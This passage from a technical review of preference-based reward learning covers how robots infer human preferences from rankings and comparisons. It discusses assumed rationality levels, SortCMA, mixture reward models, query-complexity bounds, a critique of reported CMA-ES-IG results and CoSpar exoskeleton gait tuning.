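The risk of such a collapse comes from moves that keep undoing each other. Careless answers do not necessarily cause it. The step-size rule uses random rankings as its baseline, so purely random answers leave σ roughly unchanged on average.

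### Setting β too high or too low

A Bayesian robot has to assume some value of β, and an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate. Suppose a person's true weights are (0, 1) and their true β is 1. They compare B with an ordinary handover 26 times and pick B, the better one, 19 times, which is about what the model predicts. The robot's other candidate is (1, 0), a person who cares only about speed and would choose between these two at random. The robot starts with even odds:

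| β assumed by the robot | Effect of a correct answer on the odds for the truth | Effect of a wrong answer | Odds for the truth after 26 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | × 1.17 | ÷ 1.20 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | × 1.46 | ÷ 1.86 | 18 to 1 |
| 3 | × 1.91 | ÷ 10.5 | 1 to 69 |

If β is too low, the robot learns slowly but still in the right direction. If it is too high, the robot treats each of the seven mistakes as strong evidence that the person does not care about height, and becomes confident of the wrong conclusion. A correct answer can at most double the odds that the person cares about height, because the rival hypothesis gives that answer a probability of one half, but a mistake can reduce those odds by an arbitrarily large factor as β increases.

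This example fixes the length of ω at 1. If the length could vary, the weights (0, 1/3) with β = 3 would give exactly the true probabilities, because rankings determine only the product βω. A robot that can adjust the length of ω can therefore compensate for a wrong β, as far as its prior allows.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares crossed. The robot received five answers from a simulated person. It either assumed β = 1, knew the true β, or estimated β from 20 earlier answers based on a reward it already knew. When the person was very noisy, the estimated β gave much lower regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true value.

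Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if a person chooses suboptimally, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains a best fit for any β, but it may not be the only one. At β = 0, every reward fits equally well and the robot learns nothing. Still, Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when its value is uncertain.

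When a robot also chooses which type of feedback to request, setting β too low can lead it to choose badly. In one simulation, the person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both types undervalued comparisons and asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the correct β values to choose queries improved the learned reward considerably. Even when β was the same for both types, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations if the person was noisy, but less informative if the person was reliable. Starting with a demonstration, as DemPref does, is therefore not always the best choice when the person demonstrates poorly.

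The choice of β was less of a concern when real people made the comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people each give five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The participants were following assigned rewards on a simple grid, so this result may not extend to people judging subtle differences between robot motions.

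No value of β can describe every kind of error. In the same simulations, Ghosal and colleagues tested biases outside the noisy choice model. For demonstrations, estimating β reduced regret when the simulated person was short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment, but not when the person was over-optimistic about what would happen. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the harm to learning from wrongly assuming the noisy choice model was far larger than the differences in learning between one irrationality and another. In their example, a person sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward. A robot that does not account for this short-sightedness infers that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the one further away.

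Whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the reward depends on the form of the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe. Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

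$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\omega} - \omega^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here ω̂ is the estimate, ω* is the true value, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. The bound holds if the logarithms of both sets of probabilities curve downwards by at least c in every direction of ω. Halving D, the error in the human model, then halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

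This bound probably does not carry over to rankings without extra conditions. A comparison of A with C has no curvature in the direction of height, so the queries together would have to vary every feature. A person who slips at a constant rate also breaks the assumption, for the same reason that adding slips to the model can create extra peaks.

Rankings avoid one source of error because the robot normally knows exactly which options the person chose among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who could not evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that does not realise this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In extreme cases, a robot that is wrong about the available options can update towards the opposite of the true reward. Rankings are open to the same error if the person ranks four handovers after watching only three.

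### How well SortCMA tolerates wrong answers

CMA-ES has no β to misjudge, but ranking mistakes still slow it down. Keselman and colleagues measured this with SortCMA on four standard test functions in 4 to 32 dimensions: the sphere (a plain bowl), Rosenbrock (a narrow curved valley), Ackley (many small dips around one deep one) and Zakharov (a lopsided bowl). A program answered the comparisons and flipped each answer with a constant probability p. For a wide range of p, the search still converged exponentially towards the optimum, even in 32 dimensions.

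A simple calculation suggests that random ranking errors can slow derivative-free optimisation without reversing its average direction. Suppose each generation has only two candidates, the mean moves to the winner and the reward is linear. Flipping a random share p of the answers then multiplies the average progress by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.25, the search still moves in the right direction on average, but half as fast. In larger generations, one wrong comparison can misplace several candidates in the sort, but random errors still point in no consistent direction, so later generations average them out.

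The largest losses often came from the last round, among the generations' winners, perhaps because nothing averages out errors there. If 15 winners met in a knockout, the best one would face up to four opponents, and with an error rate of p = 0.25 it would beat all four with probability only 0.32. Keselman and colleagues suggest a sorting method that repeats its comparisons. Taking the majority of three answers would cut the error rate from 25% to 16% if the errors are independent. Using the final mean of the search distribution would avoid the last round, but the person would not yet have seen that motion.

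A constant error rate is probably too harsh on the start of the search and too kind to its end. At the start the candidates differ widely, and few people would get a quarter of those comparisons wrong. Near the end the candidates are almost the same, and people can do little better than guess. The Bradley–Terry model shows how this affects the two-candidate search as the typical reward gap shrinks:

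| Typical βΔ between candidates | Error rate | Share of error-free progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 15% |
| 0.03 | 49% | 1.5% |
| any, with constant p = 0.25 | 25% | 50% |

The search can keep approaching the optimum indefinitely if the error rate is constant, but if errors depend on the gap between candidates, it loses direction once the person can no longer tell them apart. With a real person, the exponential convergence in the tests is therefore unlikely to continue all the way to the optimum. This may not matter much for a cup handover, since motions that the person cannot tell apart are usually about equally good to them. The tests are better evidence that SortCMA can find a good region than that it can find the best setting.

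The tie rule was used in nearly half of later comparisons, which supports this reading. That figure apparently comes from the researchers' own tuning sessions, because Keselman and colleagues write that they set the goals and chose between the trajectories themselves. People without their expertise might defer more often, or guess.

The tie rule also introduces a systematic error that the tests leave out. Random flips cancel out over many comparisons, but a rule that favours denser depth images biases every tie the same way. In later generations, this can steadily pull the search toward denser images until the person can see the difference and overrules the rule. Whether this is harmful depends on how well the rule matches the person's goal.

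### Learning several rewards from one set of rankings

A single reward cannot fit rankings from two people who want different things, however reliably each person answers. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Fetch robot putting away a banana. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot may knock something off. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People disagree about which shelf is best.

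In the running example, let half the rankings come from a person with weights (3, 0), who wants speed, and half from a person with weights (−3, 0), who wants a slow handover. A robot that assumes all the rankings come from one person sees A ranked above C about half the time. With each ranking, it becomes more confident that this person has no preference about speed. If it fixes the length of ω at 1, it cannot set all the weights to zero, so it puts the weight on height, which neither person cares about.

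The robot could keep a separate posterior for each person if it knew who had given each ranking. Myers and colleagues assume it does not know. They also point out that separating the data by person leaves less for each reward, and that one person can have several preferences, such as a timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Their model gives each of M rewards its own weights ω_m and a share α_m of the rankings:

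$$P(r \mid Q) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, P_{\text{PL}}(r \mid Q, \omega_m)$$

where P_PL is the Plackett–Luce probability. The robot learns all the weights and shares together by Bayes' rule.

Pairwise answers are not always enough to show that two people with different preferences gave them. For example, an ordinary handover O, with features (0, 0), can be compared with the fast handover A and the slow handover C. The person who wants speed prefers A to O with probability 0.953, and the person who wants a slow handover does so with probability 0.047. These average exactly 0.5, as do the probabilities for O against C and for A against C. One person choosing at random would give the same results, so these comparisons could not reveal that there are two people, however many were collected.

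Full rankings of the three handovers help distinguish two people with conflicting preferences from one person choosing at random. Both people usually rank O second, but one puts A first and the other puts C first. In their combined rankings, O comes second about 91% of the time, compared with a third of the time under random choice. Pairwise comparisons miss this pattern because they don't show how one person orders all three.

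Myers and colleagues build on a theorem by Zhao and others about how long the rankings must be. With unlimited data, rankings of K trajectories determine the rewards and shares, except in special cases, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

Two rewards then require K = 6, and three to six rewards require K = 8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter rankings may also work, as in the example with three handovers. Six motions are still twice as many as Dennler and colleagues asked people to hold in mind. Myers and colleagues let the person pick favourites one at a time while all six videos stay on the screen, which reduces memory load but not viewing time.

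Computing the posterior is also harder. Swapping the labels of the two rewards leaves the posterior unchanged, so every peak has a mirror image. A single random walk can get stuck at one peak, so Myers and colleagues run 100 Metropolis–Hastings walks of 200 steps each and keep only the end point of each.

They first checked whether the mixture was needed, using 100 pairs of simulated people who answered 15 random queries of six trajectories. The mixture's squared error in the weights fell as rankings arrived. With a single reward, the median error stayed roughly constant and the mean error rose, mainly because of pairs whose preferences differed widely.

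The number of rewards must be set in advance, but an overestimate seems to do little harm. When five simulated people with different rewards supplied the rankings, models with three, five or seven rewards all predicted new rankings much better than a model with one. These tests used rankings of six trajectories, for which the theorem guarantees success only with two rewards. The method can therefore work even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

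Choosing queries by information gain also helped with mixtures. In simulations of a lunar lander, it needed about 35% fewer rankings than random queries to predict answers equally well, and about 60% fewer than volume removal. With real people, Myers and colleagues compared it only with random queries. Twenty-four participants ranked lunar-lander trajectories, and each query told them to favour either a soft landing or the longest time in the air. Another 26 people, in pairs, ranked videos of the Fetch robot with the banana according to their own preferences. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both studies, needing about 35% fewer rankings for the lander and 10% fewer for the banana. The studies measured how well the model predicted new rankings, not whether people would have been happy with the robot's behaviour.

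A robot that has learned two rewards has to decide which one to use. Averaging them could produce a motion that neither person wants, but asking the current user a short question may be enough to choose between them. In the handover example, one comparison of A with C shifts the odds between the two people's rewards by a factor of about 400.

### Searching for more than one goal

Conflicting preferences are also a problem for an ordinary CMA-ES search, which can settle in only one place. The search with several Gaussians that Shih designed, called GMM-IGO, draws candidates from all of them and has the person rank them in one list. It then divides each candidate's influence among the Gaussians according to how likely each one was to have produced it. Gaussian j also has a share π_j of the next generation's candidates, which changes according to

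$$\pi_j \leftarrow \pi_j + \delta t \sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij} - \pi_j)$$

where w_i is candidate i's rank weight and r_ij is the probability that it came from Gaussian j. A Gaussian whose candidates rank highly therefore gets to produce more of them.

Shih tested the search on conflicting feedback using two artificial functions with different optima. In each generation, a random draw decided which function ranked the candidates. With an even split, the version with one Gaussian found neither optimum, because the rankings moved it towards one and then the other. The chance of finding both rose with the number of Gaussians.

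As one function supplied more of the rankings, up to 75%, the single Gaussian became more likely to settle on an optimum. The versions with several Gaussians, however, also tended to find only one optimum and lose the less common preference. A mixture posterior has an advantage here because it keeps every past ranking and can give a minority preference a small weight instead of dropping it.

Without conflicting preferences, extra Gaussians made no difference in two dimensions and reduced efficiency in five or more. Shih compared searches with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 Gaussians on 16 test problems, each with ten equally good optima. Once one Gaussian found a good region, it usually took over most of the candidates, so the search became nearly the same as one with a single Gaussian. Running one Gaussian at a time and restarting it after it converged was generally the most efficient.

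These tests used artificial functions and did not show that people with conflicting preferences would get better motions. The single-Gaussian version also lacks the evolution path and step-size control of full CMA-ES. The even-split result probably still applies to CMA-ES, since its mean would be pulled in the same opposing directions, but Shih did not test that directly.

The preferences of people who rank trajectories during the search can also conflict with those of people who don't. Keselman and colleagues tuned a simulated robot to cross streams of pedestrians according to their own goals, then showed the results to 150 people online and analysed answers from the 113 who watched every video. In one scene, 81% ranked the SortCMA robot above one with default settings, but in another, 81% ranked the default robot higher. The ranking videos did not mark collisions. When participants rated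 each robot separately with collisions marked, the SortCMA robot was among the best in all four scenes. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the unmarked collisions and partly from participants wanting something different from the researchers. A mixture model could not have found that difference from the tuning data, which contained only the researchers' choices.

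## How many rankings and how much computation each method needs

Researchers count a person's effort in rankings, in pairwise answers or in trajectories watched, and the choice of unit can change which method looks cheaper. Even two sessions of 30 queries can involve very different amounts of viewing and evidence:

| Session | Trajectories shown | Most information the answers can carry | Per trajectory |
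|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pairwise comparisons | 60 | 30 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 30 rankings of three | 90 | 78 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 30 rankings of four | 120 | 138 bits | 1.15 bits |
| 15 rankings of eleven | 165 | 379 bits | 2.30 bits |

The last row matches the budget that Keselman and colleagues gave SortCMA for tuning 12 parameters of a simulated robot among pedestrians. For 12 parameters, CMA-ES generates 11 candidates per generation by default, so 165 trajectories make 15 generations. SortCMA builds each ranking from pairwise choices, and any sorting algorithm needs at least 26 comparisons in the worst case to order 11 items. Fifteen generations can therefore take 390 comparisons or more, plus 14 to choose the best of the 15 winners. Keselman and colleagues saw the behaviour they wanted after three generations in one scene and about seven in the other three, which is 78 and about 182 comparisons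 at 26 per generation. Their tie rule decided some of these comparisons.

The figures in bits are upper limits, and mistakes reduce the information a ranking carries. If the person gets pairwise comparisons wrong a quarter of the time, each comparison carries at most 0.19 bits.

### How fast comparisons can find the best behaviour

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied how close a method can get to the best setting of d numbers after T noisy comparisons. Let f(x) be the reward a person loses when the robot performs x instead of the best behaviour. They assume that f curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction (strong convexity) and that its slope changes at a limited rate. These assumptions fit a person who has an ideal speed and height for a handover and likes it less the further the robot departs from that ideal.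 Strong convexity rules out a linear reward, which has no curvature.

They also assume that the person answers correctly with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\{\delta_0,\; \mu\,|f(x) - f(y)|^{\kappa - 1}\}$$

The constants δ₀ and μ set how reliable the person is, and κ sets how reliability depends on the gap between the two options. With κ = 1, the chance of an error stays below a fixed limit however close the options are, as in SortCMA's tests. With κ = 2, the person's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the gap, which is how the Bradley–Terry model behaves near a tie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss after T comparisons is:

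| Type of error | Limit for any method | Achieved by their algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded error rate (κ = 1) | exp(−T/d) | exp(−√(T/d)) |
| More errors near ties (κ = 2) | √(d/T) | √(d³/T) |

In the second row, halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. Going from 4 to 32 features takes at least 8 times as many, and 512 times as many with the paper's algorithm.

*Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments* (Nowak, 2013) explains that the algorithm picks one feature at random and searches along it by repeated halving. The person compares the midpoint of the current interval with a point halfway to each end, and the algorithm keeps the part that must contain the best value. To limit errors, it repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote. The options are almost tied near the best value, so the votes use most of the allowed comparisons.

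Numerical ratings would not remove this difficulty, because Jamieson and colleagues prove that with noisy ratings the loss cannot fall faster than 1/√T either. Nowak cites a tighter limit of √(d²/T) for ratings and calls the possible gain over comparisons small. But in the number of questions, the gap between that limit and the comparison algorithm is a factor of d, which is 32 with 32 features.

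The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the assumption of strong convexity. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, allow a wide range of relationships between the reward gap and the answer. When the relationship is roughly linear near a tie, as in Bradley–Terry, and f is strongly convex, their algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to bring the loss below ε, again ignoring logarithms. If f is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁴, so cutting the loss tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times.

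Even a person who never makes mistakes may have to answer many questions. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives a method for smooth convex functions that needs on the order of d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and A = LR²/ε, where L limits how fast the slope can change, R bounds the distance from the starting point to the best one, and ε is the allowed error. For A between 32 and d², no method can do much better in the worst case, even if it sees exact rewards. With 32 features and A = 100, d√A is 320, while the corresponding figures for two earlier kinds of method are 3,200 and 1,024. If the person errs at a constant rate, repeating each question and taking the majority answer preserves the dependence on d and A but requires more answers.

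According to *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), asking for the favourite of m options speeds up convergence by a factor of only about log m. Showing 16 motions per question instead of 4 would therefore halve the number of questions but double the total number of motions watched. Asking about m separate pairs in parallel speeds up convergence by a factor of about m, as long as m does not exceed d.

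A full ranking gives more information than the favourite alone. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) introduces ZO-RankSGD, in which a person ranks small random changes to the current behaviour. The method then averages the difference between winner and loser over all the pairs in the ranking. For the earlier ranking B, A, C, D, the six differences average (0.33, 1.00), a direction less than five degrees from the move CMA-ES made. In theory, smaller changes give a more accurate direction, but the paper advises keeping them large enough for people to see.

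These guarantees are for algorithms simpler than CMA-ES, which has rules for updating its covariance and step size. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (2025) credits Ye (2025) with the first explicit bounds that hold after a finite number of queries for a class of rank-based updates, and says many fundamental questions remain open.

### Learning from comparisons of poor motions

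Jamieson and colleagues derive the √(d/T) limit by confining the comparisons to a small region around the best behaviour, and the region shrinks as T grows. Richtárik and Mahran point out that such limits do not apply directly to a method that can compare any two points. This matters for a posterior method, which can learn from motions far from the best one.

Suppose a person's reward for a handover at speed s is −(s − s*)², and the robot has to find out whether the ideal speed s* is 0.1 or −0.1. If the person compares those two speeds, the rewards differ by only 0.04, and with β = 1 the person picks the better one with probability 0.51. If the person compares speeds of 1 and −1, both much worse, the rewards differ by 0.40 and the probability is 0.60. The number of answers needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount by which this probability exceeds 0.5, so the robot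 needs about 100 times as many answers with the first comparison as with the second.

The distant comparison is only useful if the robot has the right model of the reward. Suppose s* is 0.1, but this person minds excess speed twice as much as slowness. They would prefer −1 to 1, and the robot would wrongly conclude that s* is −0.1. If asked to compare 0.1 with −0.1, they would still prefer 0.1, though weakly. Modelling the reward can therefore save many questions, but it can also lead to errors that a search using only nearby comparisons would avoid.

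A feature model also lets the robot skip questions. Nowak describes a method for ranking n stored items that assumes the person prefers items closer to some ideal point in a d-dimensional feature space. Each answer rules out part of that space, and the robot asks for a new comparison only if earlier answers don't already determine the result. With consistent answers, this takes on the order of d log n questions. For 1,000 stored handovers and four features, d log n is about 28, whereas sorting without features takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. A version that tolerates errors needs on the order of d log² n questions, or about 190. The figures of 28 and 190 leave out constant factors.

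### Thirty rankings with 4 to 32 features

In the simulation where the accuracy of information gain fell as features were added, Dennler and colleagues also chose queries with CMA-ES and with their combined method, CMA-ES-IG. Each cell gives alignment, then regret, averaged over the 30 rankings of four trajectories:

| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 / 0.116 | 0.908 / 0.157 | 0.882 / 0.265 |
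| 8 | 0.849 / 0.332 | 0.847 / 0.413 | 0.810 / 0.492 |
| 16 | 0.606 / 1.243 | 0.692 / 0.995 | 0.718 / 0.759 |
| 32 | 0.374 / 2.115 | 0.457 / 1.876 | 0.517 / 1.453 |

Information gain did best with four features, but CMA-ES did better than information gain with 16 and 32. Dennler and colleagues write that information gain did not significantly outperform CMA-ES with four or eight features, but their own analysis gives p = 0.020 for the difference in alignment with four features. CMA-ES's lead in alignment is significant with 16 and 32 features (p < 0.001), while its lead in regret is borderline with 16 (p = 0.049) and not significant with 32 (p = 0.096).

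In all three conditions of this experiment, the robot estimated the weights with the same Bayesian update and only the choice of trajectories differed, so the experiment did not test Bayesian inference against CMA-ES. The alignment of 0.457 is the accuracy of a posterior that learned from queries chosen by CMA-ES. A search without a posterior would deliver the motion at the mean of the search distribution, but alignment and regret do not measure how good that motion was.

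The conditions were also not ideal for CMA-ES, because four candidates per generation is well below its default. Dennler and colleagues used the standard initial step size of 0.5 but found that CMA-ES tended to do better with smaller values.

The paper describes 100 simulated people per condition, but its statistics imply about 30 in this experiment. For two groups of equal size N, the t statistic equals the effect size times √(N/2). With four features, one comparison has t = 53.21 and an effect size of 13.74, which gives N = 30. The other comparisons in the experiment give similar values. The large differences still hold with 30 per condition, but the small ones are less certain than they would be with 100.

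These figures are uncertain, because some of them differ from those in an earlier report of the experiment. That report, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), gives almost the same figures for 16 features, so the later paper does not seem to be an independent replication. With 32 features, however, the alignment of CMA-ES was 0.488 in the 2024 report and 0.457 in the later paper, although its regret was 1.876 in both. With eight features, CMA-ES-IG had lower regret than CMA-ES in the 2024 report (0.393 against 0.479) but higher regret in the later paper.

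The scale of the rewards is also puzzling. If the features fill a ball of radius 1 and the true weights have length at most 1, every reward lies between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2. But the reported average regret for information gain with 32 features is 2.115.

The alignments are higher than this description allows. With β = 1, each pick in a ranking adds at most 1 to the curvature of the log-likelihood, summed over all directions. Thirty rankings of four contain 90 picks between two or more options, so the curvature is at most 90, or 2.8 per weight. Each weight then has a standard error of at least 0.6, while the weights in a 32-dimensional vector of length 1 are typically about 0.18 in size. The average alignment should therefore be no higher than about 0.28 even after the last ranking, but the reported averages over the run range from 0.374 to 0.517. The experiment probably used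 larger rewards or a higher β than the description implies, which would make the simulated people more reliable.

### Why information gain may have fallen behind

Dennler and colleagues relate their result to earlier findings that Bayesian optimisation works best with fewer than 10 dimensions and that CMA-ES is often more competitive between about 10 and 500. Those findings may not apply here, because Bayesian optimisation usually models an unknown function of almost any shape. Bayesian updating here only has to estimate the 32 weights of a linear function, and the log-likelihood is concave.

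If the robot calculated information gain exactly, its next query would be at least as informative on average as any query CMA-ES could propose from the same posterior. If the robot's alignment falls far behind that of CMA-ES and the gap keeps growing, that suggests a problem in the calculation, although even an exact calculation wouldn't guarantee the best alignment over a whole run.

Too few posterior samples could cause this. Dennler and colleagues mention importance sampling as one way to represent the posterior but do not report how many samples they used. Alignment is an average over the posterior, so with a fixed set of samples it cannot exceed that of the best sample. The best of 1,000 random directions in 32 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.5 with the true weights, and the best of 100 has about 0.4. Too few samples would limit the accuracy of all three methods, but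 would harm information gain most because it also uses the samples to choose its queries.

The search for the best query may also have failed. Each query consists of four trajectories with 32 features each, so the optimiser had to choose 128 numbers, and the paper doesn't name the optimiser it used.

The formula itself may be partly responsible. In the main text, Dennler and colleagues calculate the robot's uncertainty about the answer from only the most probable weights instead of the whole posterior. The earlier example with posterior probabilities of 0.226, 0.770 and 0.004 shows the difference:

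| Next query | Standard information gain | Score using only the most probable weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.17 bits | 0.20 bits |
| A and B | 0.34 bits | 0 bits |

The modified score picks the less informative query because it ignores uncertainty about whether the most probable weights are correct. The appendix of the same paper gives the standard formula, so the experiment may have used either formula.

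A fairer test would give all the methods a well-sampled posterior and use information gain to score a large shared pool of queries, as Bıyık and colleagues did when they compared it with volume removal. Without such a test, the results with 16 and 32 features show only that this implementation of information gain fell behind, not that posterior methods necessarily do.

### Four simulated robot tasks

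With four features, information gain also had the best average accuracy in more realistic tasks. Dennler and colleagues tested the three methods on landing a spacecraft, driving on a highway, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. The features came from a random neural network for the lander, a trained autoencoder for driving, four appearance settings for the face and a compressed speech representation for the voice. The effect sizes in these tasks do match 100 runs per condition. Each cell again gives alignment, then regret:

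| Task | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.933 / 0.019 | 0.903 / 0.037 | 0.921 / 0.023 |
| Driving | 0.948 / 0.016 | 0.928 / 0.032 | 0.933 / 0.028 |
| Face design | 0.960 / 0.005 | 0.943 / 0.016 | 0.946 / 0.015 |
| Voice design | 0.852 / 0.017 | 0.815 / 0.033 | 0.801 / 0.082 |

Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the other methods in any task. The voice results in the table contradict this, since CMA-ES-IG trails information gain by 0.051 in alignment and 0.065 in regret. The appendix gives different voice results, with alignments of 0.94 for information gain, 0.92 for CMA-ES and 0.93 for CMA-ES-IG, which support the conclusion. Information gain ranks first in both versions.

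They also suggest that the CMA-ES methods may cope better with imperfect feature spaces, because all the methods performed more similarly here than in the first experiment. The gap between CMA-ES-IG and information gain narrowed in three of the four tasks. Plain CMA-ES showed no such improvement, trailing information gain in alignment by 0.017 to 0.037 in these tasks, compared with 0.020 in the first experiment with four features.

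### Computing time beside viewing time

In tests by Dennler and colleagues, choosing a query by information gain took an average of 418 milliseconds with four features, 805 with eight, 2,287 with 16 and 6,256 with 32. CMA-ES took 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds and CMA-ES-IG about 4 to 5. With 32 features, information gain was roughly 30,000 times slower than CMA-ES.

The difference is much smaller for the person giving the rankings. Watching four nine-second handovers takes at least 36 seconds, so a session of 30 rankings involves at least 18 minutes of viewing. Choosing the queries by information gain would add about three minutes with 32 features and 13 seconds with four. With 32 features, the six-second pause before each query is annoying, but if better queries reduced the number of rankings needed by a fifth, they would save more time than the pauses add.

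These times cover only choosing the query. Getting reward weights from a CMA-ES session also requires running the Bayesian update, as Dennler and colleagues did.

Longer rankings make an exact calculation of information gain much slower, because the robot must consider every possible order. With 1,000 posterior samples, scoring one candidate query means computing 24,000 ranking probabilities for four trajectories and 720,000 for six. The CMA-ES update needs only the order the person gives.

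## Methods that combine a posterior with a search for the best behaviour

The posterior methods described so far mostly try to learn reward weights, and the search methods try to find the best motion. But keeping a posterior and trying to learn the weights are separate choices:

| | Questions aim to learn the weights | Questions aim to find the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior kept | volume removal, information gain | maximum regret, preferential Bayesian optimisation |
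| No posterior | fitting a single weight vector to random comparisons | CMA-ES, SortCMA |

The maximum-regret rule of Wilde, Kulić and Smith keeps a posterior over the weights but limits questions to differences that would change the robot's behaviour. Preferential Bayesian optimisation drops the weights altogether. CMA-ES-IG, proposed by Dennler and colleagues, maintains a posterior over the weights while running a CMA-ES search.

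### A posterior over how good each behaviour is

Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps a posterior over f(x), the reward of each behaviour x, where x is any short list of settings, such as the length and duration of a step. The person compares behaviours, and the robot uses the posterior to decide which to try next. Like CMA-ES, the method is derivative-free, because it doesn't need the derivatives of the reward with respect to the settings.

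The prior is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the rewards of any set of behaviours as jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two behaviours are correlated. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Similar behaviours then have similar rewards, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The person's answers follow a choice model much like Bradley–Terry:

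$$P(x \succ x') = \Phi_N\!\left(\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right)$$

where Φ_N is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_n is the amount of noise in the person's judgement of each behaviour. The exact posterior is not Gaussian, so practical methods use the Laplace approximation.

Suppose a person prefers a fast handover (speed 1) to an ordinary one (speed 0). With s = ℓ = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1, the posterior mean of the reward at different speeds is:

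| Speed | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | −0.38 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The robot predicts that a speed of 2 would be slightly better still, but it has almost no information about a speed of 5. Unlike a linear reward, which would have kept rising with speed, the Gaussian process can represent a person whose favourite speed lies in the middle of the range. However, each answer gives information only about nearby behaviours, so the robot needs many more answers when there are many settings to explore.

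### CoSpar and exoskeleton gaits

Atalante is an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints, designed for people with impaired leg mobility. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tuned its walk with an algorithm called CoSpar. They computed a library of stable gaits in advance, and CoSpar chose which gait the wearer should try next.

CoSpar samples a reward function from the Gaussian-process posterior and runs the gait that is best under that function. The chance of trying a gait therefore equals its posterior probability of being the best. At first the samples differ widely, so the wearer tries varied gaits. Later the samples are more alike, and most trials fall in the region the wearer likes.

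After each trial, the wearer says whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Tucker and colleagues limited the comparison to the previous trial because people have trouble remembering more than two gaits. Comparing consecutive trials gives 149 comparisons from 150 trials, whereas showing a fresh pair each time gives 75. In simulations with 150 trials, fresh pairs led to the slowest learning.

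The wearer can also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. CoSpar treats the suggestion as if the wearer had compared the two gaits and preferred the suggested one, although the wearer hasn't tried it. A designer can give these imagined comparisons less weight than real ones. Suggestions improved the results in every simulated setting, but the simulated suggestions always pointed toward increasing reward, which a real person's might not.

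Three able-bodied people each used CoSpar for 20 trials to find their preferred step length. The library contained 15 lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, spaced so that people could feel the difference between neighbours. After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the preferred lengths to a fairly small region. At the end, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest estimated reward, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the order CoSpar predicted, which random rankings would do once in 216 times.

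The result is good evidence that CoSpar learned which step lengths each person liked and disliked, but weaker evidence that it found the best one, since the test did not compare the chosen length with similar ones or with a gait chosen by another method. One of the three people also tuned step length together with step duration, and then with step width, and the blind rankings again matched the preferences CoSpar had learned.

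Tucker and colleagues also measured the wearers' energy use, but it did not reflect their preferences because the exoskeleton does the work of walking. Energy use was a suitable target in the earlier study that used CMA-ES to tune an exoskeleton's assistance, but in Tucker's study only the wearer could judge comfort.

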